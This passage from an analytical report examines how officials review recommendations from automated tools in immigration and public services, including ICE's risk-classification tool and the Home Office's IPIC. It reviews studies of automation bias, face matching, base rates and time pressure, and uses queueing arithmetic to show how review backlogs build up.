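Privacy International obtained the IPIC documents after a year of freedom of information requests. It says officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. It also says they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from "rubberstamping" the advice. The ICO's notice does not mention the rule about explanations, so that detail relies on Privacy International's reading of the documents.

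The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. This doesn't contradict Privacy International, since the form can make rejecting a recommendation tedious even when guidance encourages it. If a caseworker has 60 recommendations to clear and each rejection takes three minutes to explain, rejecting a third of them adds an hour to her day.

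Asking for explanations is reasonable because they help the people who maintain the rules see where those rules go wrong. But wrongly accepting a recommendation is also an error, and this arrangement collects no explanation for it. The longer window for changing rejections also favors the tool, because it gives people more time to switch to the tool's recommendation than to abandon it.

In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) to the ICO, Privacy International argues that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations from IPIC, and from a second tool for reviewing electronic monitoring, with little scrutiny. It says some decisions may in effect be solely automated, which would breach Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Data on how often caseworkers accept and reject recommendations would be useful evidence, though a high acceptance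 rate could also mean that the rules are good.

The American tool provides better evidence about what officials do. ICE officers had to give reasons whenever they disagreed with the RCA, whether it recommended detention or release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that while the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that advice well over half the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. If paperwork were the main obstacle to disagreeing, they should have followed both kinds of advice about equally often.

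Automation bias can't explain that difference either, because it should have affected decisions in both directions. A more likely explanation is the consequences an officer faces for disagreeing with the system. If she releases someone who goes on to commit a crime, her supervisor will hear about it, while a needless detention may never come up. Hausman suggests that the pattern may reflect officers' lack of independence, and contrasts them with criminal court judges, who in some studies overrode recommendations to detain quite often.

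### When a face match contradicts a document

Similar pressures could affect an agent who uses the face-matching app Mobile Fortify. According to Froude, DHS says the app can "determine or verify" a person's identity. Verifying an identity means checking the one the person claims, so their documents still count, but if the app determines who the person is, a match might outweigh their passport. DHS's phrase doesn't make clear what an agent should do if the app and the passport conflict. An agent who had to justify trusting the passport over the app, but not the reverse, would be in much the same position as the Home Office caseworker, with less time to decide and the person standing in front of her.

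David Hathaway, the sheriff of Santa Cruz County, Arizona, told Baratta that something like this happened to his wife, Karen. At a land crossing from Mexico, a different CBP system, which compares travellers' faces with the photos in their travel documents, flagged her. Officers detained her in a room and took her phone. She later realised that she wasn't wearing glasses in her passport photo, and she now avoids wearing them when she crosses.

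This is one family's account, and a mismatch is a fair reason for an officer to look more closely. The second flag is harder to defend. According to the sheriff, the computer flagged her again because officers had detained her before, so the first flag raised her priority for the second check even though she had only changed her appearance slightly.

### Taking an answer away

The RCA could originally make four recommendations: detain without bond, detain with the option of release on bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. Bond is money that a detainee pays to be let out while the case continues. ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015, under President Obama, and the release recommendation in June 2017, under President Trump. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor.

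According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, DHS said it removed "release" from the tool's recommendations to bring ICE's processes into line with an executive order. Trump signed the order early in his first term to end "catch and release".

In *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), Hausman analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office. He wrote it for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against ICE, when he was a doctoral student and a former lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. The table covers only people whom the tool rated low risk for both flight and danger.

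| Low-risk cases in New York | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 874 | 322 |
| Tool recommended release | 599 (69%) | 0 |
| ICE released the person | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| ICE set a bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| ICE detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports the lawsuit's figures for the fall, from 47 percent to 3 percent. The 47 percent figure seems to include people who were offered bond, while the 3 percent figure seems to leave them out. Counted the same way, the fall is almost as large, from 47 percent to about 4 percent.

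The yearly figures suggest that the software was only partly to blame. In 2018 the tool sent 144 of the 163 low-risk cases to a supervisor and recommended detention in only 19. ICE detained 158 of the 163, so supervisors must have chosen detention in at least 139 of the 144 cases left to them. Koulish and Evans also found that officers in New York began to follow the new policy and depart from the tool's release advice in February 2017, four months before ICE changed the tool.

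The earlier change is even harder to interpret. Across all risk levels, the share of people the New York office detained without bond rose from 60 percent in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015, the year the bond recommendation disappeared. But the number of cases halved over the same period, and the government had just announced new enforcement priorities under the label "felons, not families", so the office may have been arresting a different group of people.

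To distinguish the effect of the software change from a gradual hardening of attitudes, Hausman's 2025 article uses a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions shortly before June 5, 2017, with decisions shortly after. A software change should produce a sudden shift rather than a gradual trend. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell abruptly from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

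That is good evidence that the software had an effect beyond that of the change in political mood. But Hausman could not fully separate the effect of removing the word "release" from those of other changes. At the same time, ICE changed the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often overall. After the changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered a release.

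### The agencies' case for ranking

Officials have to rank cases with or without software because there are always more cases than they can handle. Where the Border Patrol is short of agents, as on the northern border, some alerts will wait however they are ranked. CBP's spokesperson told Baratta that constant surveillance reduces the need for manpower. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC frees staff to work on cases instead of searching for the next one. It added that staff consider the same factors whether they use the tool or work by hand.

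If a hundred caseworkers each rely on their own sense of what is urgent, two people in the same situation may wait very different lengths of time, and no one could say why. Written rules treat them alike, and a manager can change the rules for everybody at once. Hausman also cites evidence from criminal bail that algorithms may predict flight and reoffending better than people do. Koulish and Evans recall that scholars and immigrant advocates originally hoped the RCA would reduce detention for similar reasons.

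However, a bad rule applied consistently still produces bad decisions. After June 2017, ICE's New York office detained 96 percent of the people its own tool rated as low risk. That was extremely consistent, but the office could still have been wrong to detain nearly all of them.

One clear advantage of software over private judgment is that it can keep a record. ICE's system stored each recommendation next to the final decision, so the New York Civil Liberties Union could request the data and Hausman could analyse it. The Home Office gives up part of this advantage when it redacts IPIC's rules. Its worry about people gaming the system is a reasonable ground for withholding the exact criteria, but less so for withholding a general account of which kinds of case come first.

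### Departing from orders, or following contested ones

In the patrol example, the software departs from the commander's intent because it ranks alerts by apprehensions, while she wants life to come first. If someone showed her the list and explained it, she would ask for a different order, and an engineer could probably supply one. Testing helps with this kind of failure, and so does an overseer who notices that the wrong alerts keep ranking highest.

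In 2017, by contrast, ICE's leaders wanted more detention, changed the tool to recommend it, and got it. Hausman describes this as a policy decision that ICE carried out through its software. An elected government is entitled to set enforcement priorities, and a tool that quietly ignored them would override the government's decision. People who object to the result are objecting to the policy, so a more accurate risk score would not resolve their objection.

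But the agency's leaders are themselves bound by federal regulations, which require a case-by-case decision based on danger and flight risk for immigrants whose detention is discretionary, as Koulish and Evans explain. A tool can therefore do what the leaders want and still depart from the law they are supposed to apply. The name "risk assessment" makes this harder to notice, because a detainee or judge who reads that a risk tool did not recommend release will naturally assume that the person was risky. Hausman suggests that agencies make such changes as openly as any other change of policy.

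Overseers inside the agency could do little about the change, since they answered to the leaders who had made it. In 2020, after a challenge from outside the agency, a federal court ordered the New York office to return to deciding cases individually, according to UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020). ICE agreed to a settlement in 2022 but denied that it had ever had a "No-Release Policy", according to Documented.

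The detention rate later rose again. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). They put the detention rate at 99.8 percent. Biden was president for most of that period. The court has since ordered ICE to comply and kept it under monitoring until it does, according to The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation that helped bring the case.

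## Do officials notice when the system is wrong?

Researchers can tell whether officials notice a system's errors only in cases where somebody knows the correct answer, and those are rare outside a laboratory. When ICE officers overrode their tool's advice to release someone, for example, the records did not show whether the officers were right. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, often with students or paid online participants, and only a few studies cover people at work.

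The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, rejecting a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Training staff to be more sceptical may lead them to accept fewer wrong matches but also reject more correct ones.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants had ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether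 to describe its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

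But many people who switched were correcting a mistake, because about half the advice was right. Taking advice was also fairly sensible for most participants, who were doing little better than guessing. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given them 2.5.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer version of the experiment that measured errors directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 civilians from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a visual guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the civilians switched to the wrong answer about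 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI chatbots had become familiar. Adjusting for practice scores and AI knowledge helps, but it can't remove every difference between the two groups.

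The same paper's figure for how often people rejected correct advice is doubtful. It reports that both groups did so in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. But the civilians' total of 1,592 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. The advice would have been correct in roughly 800 of those rounds, and the paper counts 718 rejections. People are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice and kept their original answer nine times out of ten. Many had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

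### Does it help to judge first?

Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates are likely to reoffend. The system shows its rating, and an official confirms or modifies it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, imitated this arrangement to test whether seeing the rating first affects the official's decision.

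In the first experiment, 150 online volunteers from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its first two ratings agreed with the statements and its third contradicted them. About half the volunteers saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgment, and the rest judged first.

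On the case that the AI got wrong, 66 percent of the volunteers who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen the AI's rating. This looks like anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they receive and adjust too little. But when the volunteers who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43 percent finished with the right answer. At that step, 34 percent of the other group were right, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

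Only 25 of the 150 volunteers accepted the AI's wrong rating. Another 58 chose the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. An agency that counted how often its staff pressed "confirm" would conclude that these people had resisted the AI rather well, even though most of them answered wrongly.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants judged nine cases with clearer evidence, rating the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, against 28 for those who had already seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage of judging first disappeared again once everyone had seen the AI's wrong ratings, and only about 30 percent of each group got all three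 of those cases right.

Seeing a correct rating first improved people's judgments in the first experiment, but made no significant difference in the larger second one. Asking officials to record their own view first may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and it gives the agency a judgment that the AI has not influenced. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human decide, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee examine any disagreement. That would require more staff, which border agencies in particular may not have.

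### Advice that fits a prejudice

Officials may also trust a system more in some cases than in others. In a 2022 article on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider both automation bias and "selective adherence", which means following advice when it matches a stereotype. A benefits caseworker with automation bias might accept a wrong fraud score for any claimant, while one who adheres selectively would accept it for a claimant from a group she distrusts but question the same score for somebody else.

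In training, a general warning that AI makes mistakes might help the first caseworker, but the second already knows this. She checks the system when its advice surprises her, so her override rate could look healthy.

Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen that found a similar pattern in predictions of reoffending. Participants relied more on the algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

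In the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

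A third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model trained without the applicants' gender or nationality. The rest used a "generic" model trained with both, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair model in line with their own preferences, so human oversight can reintroduce bias that engineers have removed from a model.

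The Commission's summaries give different impressions of how much the AI mattered. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which suggests that they mostly did what they wanted. EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not it was fair, which suggests that they couldn't or didn't tell the difference. Both statements could be true if the advice had a weak effect that was about the same for the fair and unfair models.

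The professionals also had a reason to follow the biased, generic models, which predicted performance correctly about 91 or 92 percent of the time in the researchers' tests, compared with about 85 percent for the fair models. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Some may well have noticed the discrimination but not considered it an error their employer wanted corrected.

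### Can trained staff match a face?

A face match is either right or wrong, so errors are easier to count. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested passport-issuing officers working without AI. The officers compared photographs with the people who presented them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but neither length of experience nor training explained why.

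The following year, a partly overlapping team added face-recognition software. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) modelled its task on the Australian Passport Office's search for people applying under a second name. The software compared an applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. A reviewer then had to decide whether the applicant was among them.

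In the first experiment, 36 students were right in 45 percent of cases with adult applicants and 39 percent with children. The applicant was in half the lists, so somebody who always answered "not there" would have scored 50 percent but caught no fraud. The earlier photographs were often many years old, and the software had filled the rest of each list with lookalikes. Better software could make the reviewer's job harder, because the wrong faces it returns will look more like the right one.

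The second experiment included 24 passport officers who used this kind of software at work, and they did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, did better by 20 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the group was small, and the office had selected the examiners as well as trained them. *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a later paper in the same line of research, covers which staff should do the work and how to choose them.

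These studies are over ten years old and the software has improved, so they do not show how accurate current systems are. Their findings about human reviewers are more likely to still apply, because updating the software does not make reviewers better at matching faces. A benchmark that counts a success whenever the right face appears in the list will overstate how often the agency identifies the right person if reviewers then fail to pick that face out.

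The 2014 result is also relevant to the AI Act's requirement that two people verify a remote biometric match. If each reviewer wrongly accepted 14 percent of false matches and their errors were independent, both would accept only about 2 percent (0.14 × 0.14). But two people comparing the same lookalikes will probably make some of the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second reviewer would accept every false match the first had accepted, and the figure would stay at 14 percent.

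### When most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if its targets are rare. Suppose a surveillance tower picks up 10,000 movements, 50 of them by people and the rest by animals, vehicles or blowing vegetation. It detects 95 percent of the people and wrongly reports 1 percent of everything else as a person.

The tower will raise about 47 true alerts (0.95 × 50 = 47.5) and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5). Only about one alert in three is real, even though the tower wrongly flags just 1 percent of movements not made by people. This result depends as much on the base rate, the share of movements made by people, as on the quality of the detector.

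| People among 10,000 movements | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.75 | 99.95 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 47.5 | 9.95 | 83% |

If the same tower, with the same software, stood on a quieter stretch of border where people made five of the 10,000 movements, only about one alert in 22 would be real. A supplier's accuracy figure from a busy test site is therefore little help to a commander in predicting how many false alerts agents at a quiet station will have to check.

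An agent who has correctly dismissed 20 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next alert to be false too, and she may give it less time. People searching images also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. White and colleagues put the applicant's true match in half their lists to get reliable measurements in a short test, but true matches are very rare in many real searches. Their test may therefore understate how often reviewers miss a true match at work.

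People can also rely too much on a system because it is almost always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An agency should still want fewer false alerts, but its agents will then have less practice disagreeing with the system and less reason to expect that they need to.

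Human review also loses some of the people the tower found. Suppose the agent correctly judges 90 percent of true alerts and 90 percent of false ones. She sends out about 53 patrols, and 81 percent of them find somebody, up from one in three. But she also dismisses alerts for about five real people, while the tower missed only two or three. Whether avoiding about 90 wasted patrols justifies missing these people depends on what happens to them, and in a desert some could die.

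She can do very little about the people the tower missed. About one in 4,000 of the 9,853 movements that raised no alert was a person. If the system kept pictures of all these movements and she examined each for ten seconds, she would need about 11 hours on average to find one person. Telling her to be more vigilant would not help much. These errors need a second sensor or a change in the detector's settings.

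### Call screeners who looked past the score

The main field evidence that officials can resist a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" calls about possible abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool, trained on past cases, that condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

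A technical fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated certain scores from incomplete histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those where the law left the worker no choice.

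The workers used the tool. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label according to the corrected calculation, the share they screened in rose from 58 percent before the tool arrived to 71 percent afterwards. But they followed the label less often when it was wrong, screening in 57 percent of the calls that carried it by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all calls that carried it.

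The workers did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30 percent of the others. The investigations suggest this was good judgment. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls that had been screened in, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same range.

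Unlike a border agent who has only a tower's picture and label, the hotline workers had information that the tool lacked. They had listened to the call, which the tool's data did not include, and they could open the administrative records to find the correct history where the tool had used a zero. They had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later, who have always had a score in front of them, would do as well.

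The Allegheny results have limits too. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory, workers still sent 57 percent for investigation, so many families received a visit even though their scores should have been lower. The researchers saw no clear pattern of correction for overestimated scores below the highest range. A "correct" score in this study is only what the tool would have produced with the right data, and it could still be a poor estimate of the danger to a particular child.

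The workers did not necessarily notice that a score was wrong, either. If a worker screened in a call because she heard something alarming on the phone, the figures would be the same even if she never thought about the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they did not discover it. They corrected many individual cases, but the system stayed broken. A supervisor who saw only their decisions could have mistaken the overrides for ordinary differences of opinion.

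### Checking a language model's work

Checking a language model is a different task because its errors can appear in fluent text that looks as reasonable as the rest. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee a model that had graded students' answers. Participants had a sample solution and the points the model had awarded, and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

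Many of them tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the model's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to improve the design of oversight software and did not measure how many errors people caught. Selective checking makes sense, but it works only if the overseer knows where the model tends to fail. Someone who looked only at borderline answers could miss an unusual mistake on an easy one.

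### What a laboratory can show about serving officers

Agudo and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the AI's rating either before or after making their own judgment, so the order very probably caused the 29-point gap in accuracy on the case the AI got wrong. An agency's own records can rarely establish cause, because offices that use a system differently also tend to differ in their staff and cases.

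But the size of an effect in a laboratory is a poor guide to how often officers make mistakes. The AI was wrong in a third of the cases that Agudo and colleagues used and in about half the aircraft rounds, while a working system may be wrong much less often. Participants worked for minutes or an hour, without a night shift, a supervisor or the time pressure that other experiments study separately. Their answers also didn't put anyone at risk of prison or death. Higher stakes might make officers more careful, or more willing to use the system's recommendation to avoid blame.

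The choice of test subjects also matters. Agudo and colleagues defend using lay volunteers by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. The passport officers matched faces no better than students did, which supports this view, but the results for the specialist examiners and the West Point cadets do not support it. An official's job title is evidently a poor predictor of how well she will notice errors, so an agency would have to test its own staff on their own task, perhaps by planting cases with known answers among the real ones.

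Few of the volunteers accepted the fictitious system's error, but officials in Catalonia disagree with the real system, RisCanvi, only 3.2 percent of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. They also report that only about 18 percent of the inmates whom RisCanvi rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement may reflect severe automation bias. However, most inmates could be low risk and correctly rated as such, in which case officials would be right to agree nearly every time. How often officials disagree with the high ratings would be a better measure.

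Even that figure would not show whether a particular official was biased, because the true answer is often unknown. If she detains someone because of a high score, nobody can observe what that person would have done if free. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. Experts would have more evidence if agencies kept the data Allegheny County had, including the score each worker saw, the information needed to recalculate it, and the decision that followed. The county also disclosed the fault, a step De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as uncommon.

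## What does time pressure do to human review?

Alerts pile up when they arrive nearly as fast as officials can check them, so some of the delay that people blame on human review comes from having too few reviewers. Officials can shorten the wait by spending less time on each alert, but in several experiments people who had to hurry relied more on the AI's advice, including its bad advice.

### How a queue builds up

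Suppose one agent reviews all the alerts at a station and takes 75 seconds on average, so she can handle 48 an hour. If 40 arrive each hour, she is busy five-sixths of the time, but alerts can still back up because they don't arrive evenly. Three may come in one minute and none in the next ten, and she can't use the quiet period to review later alerts in advance.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this case. Let λ be the average number of alerts that arrive per hour and μ the number the agent can review per hour. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is

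W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If an agent can review 48 alerts an hour and 40 arrive, the delay is 1/(48 − 40) of an hour, or 7.5 minutes. If 46 arrive, it is 1/(48 − 46) of an hour, or 30 minutes. The workload rises by 15 percent and the delay quadruples, because the delay depends on the agent's spare capacity, which falls from eight alerts an hour to two. If 50 alerts an hour keep arriving, the backlog keeps growing.

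| Alerts per hour | Agents | Time per review | Average time until review ends | Reviews finished within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 75 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 49% |
| 46 | 1 | 75 seconds | 30 minutes | 15% |
| 46 | 1 | 60 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 69% |
| 46 | 2, sharing one queue | 75 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 96% |

If the agent with 46 alerts an hour cuts each review from 75 seconds to 60, she can handle 60 an hour, and the average delay falls from 30 minutes to 4.3. The delay falls so much because an alert in the 30-minute case spends almost 29 minutes waiting and only 75 seconds under review. This gives a busy agency a clear reason to shorten its checks.

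The formula assumes one reviewer who works without breaks, takes alerts in order of arrival and abandons none. Arrivals must be random and independent, at a steady average rate, and review times must vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. (The last row of the table uses the equivalent formula for two reviewers.)

Delays at real stations can be longer or shorter than these figures. A group of walkers may set off several sensors at once, which lengthens the queue. More uniform review times shorten it, and if every review took exactly 75 seconds, the average delay would be about 16 minutes instead of 30. The queue would also take days to approach its 30-minute long-run average, so an agent who began an eight-hour shift with no backlog would usually see shorter delays. The exact figures are therefore only illustrative, but delay rises steeply near full capacity even under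 much looser assumptions.

The agency could also reduce the number of alerts by using a stricter detector setting. Where real crossings are rare, most alerts may be false. Cutting alerts from 46 an hour to 40 would reduce the average delay to 7.5 minutes, but it would probably also remove alerts for some real people.

### What hurried people do with advice

The queueing formula does not include accuracy, so the accuracy lost to a shorter check has to be measured in experiments. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave online participants logic puzzles in which they had to choose the best medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a set of treatment rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but weaker one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. With half credit for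 the weaker medicine, the AI alone would have scored 0.70.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some, chosen at random, saw two timers, one for the whole session and one recommending 60 seconds per alien. When the second timer ran out, its digits turned red and it began counting below zero, but nothing else happened.

| Arrangement | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best, without and with timers |
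|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 and 44 | – |
| AI's advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 and 41 | 41% and 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 and 55 | 36% and 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timers raised the rate of following bad advice from 41 to 59 percent. Their overall score barely fell, while the score of people without AI fell by 15 points. The AI helped people in a hurry because most of its advice was good and following it saved time.

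A human overseer's job is to improve on what the system would do alone. The people who saw the AI's advice first added about 0.07 to its score without timers and about 0.04 with them. These are small differences between averages that have some statistical error, so the exact loss is uncertain. But an agency that looked only at the overall score could easily miss that its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

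The average also combines two groups, which Swaroop and colleagues separated by how often participants followed bad advice. Under time pressure, the half who followed it less often were more accurate than the AI alone, while the other half were not significantly better than the AI. The researchers could also predict from the first half of the session who would follow bad advice in the second half. An agency might use the same method to find out which of its reviewers improve on the AI's accuracy when they are busy.

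Asking people to answer before they saw the advice helped under time pressure, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle. If 60 cases an hour joined a queue for one reviewer working at these speeds, the formula gives an average delay of about 2 minutes when the advice comes first and 11 minutes when the reviewer answers first. This safeguard therefore needs spare staff time, and an agency that introduces it without adding any may soon face pressure to drop it.

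In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, the rate of following bad advice was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people who had worked with timers kept up much the same pace without them. If border agents behave the same way, an agent who learns to clear alerts quickly on a busy night may keep doing so on a quiet one.

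### Professionals in a hurry

The alien puzzles needed no expertise, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts on a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts assessed 20 images alone, then again after a two-week break with estimates from a working AI system. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

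An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true share, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25 percent. In about 7 percent of the assessments with AI, an expert whose own estimate had been correct switched to an incorrect one after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. Time limits did not make these reversals more frequent, but they made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts also gave the AI's estimate significantly more weight when time was short.

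These results are compatible. Suppose an expert first says 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30, which crosses the threshold. If she settles on 35 instead because she is in a hurry, that is still one reversal, but the error is bigger. The study was also small enough that a moderate change in the frequency of reversals would have been hard to detect. With 28 experts and 20 images, 7 percent is about 39 reversals, divided between the timed and untimed images.

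Overall, the AI improved the experts' accuracy and reduced the harm that time limits did when the experts worked alone. More experienced experts relied on it less. These results are a little more encouraging than the puzzle results, though a pathologist has years of practice at making the judgment without AI, and a new border agent may have very little.

Pressure to be accurate doesn't seem to offset the effects of time pressure. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people rely more on AI advice, use it less appropriately and score lower. When people instead stood to lose money, they took 40 percent longer to make their first decision and 10 percent longer to consider the advice, but they still used the advice less appropriately and were less accurate overall. An agency that threatens to penalize reviewers for mistakes might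 therefore lengthen its queue without improving decisions.

Papers disagree about how firm this evidence is. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. But one of the supporting studies it lists is the paper by Swaroop and colleagues, whose smaller experiment found no significant increase in following bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed and cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

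Part of the disagreement may come from when people are rushed. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. Giving people less time for this last step usually reduced their reliance on the AI, perhaps because they kept their first answer. A border agent usually sees the tower's label together with the picture, before she has formed her own view. Her situation is therefore closer to the puzzles in which people saw the advice before answering, and those gave the clearest sign that people in a hurry follow bad advice.

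### Five minutes for a drone, four days for a travel permit

The time available for review varies widely between border systems. The drones that the US Border Patrol is researching would have to launch within five minutes of an alert. Rahman reports that their AI could track several targets by day or night and work out their locations before alerting agents. The agency may invite some vendors to demonstrate their drones before it decides whether to buy any.

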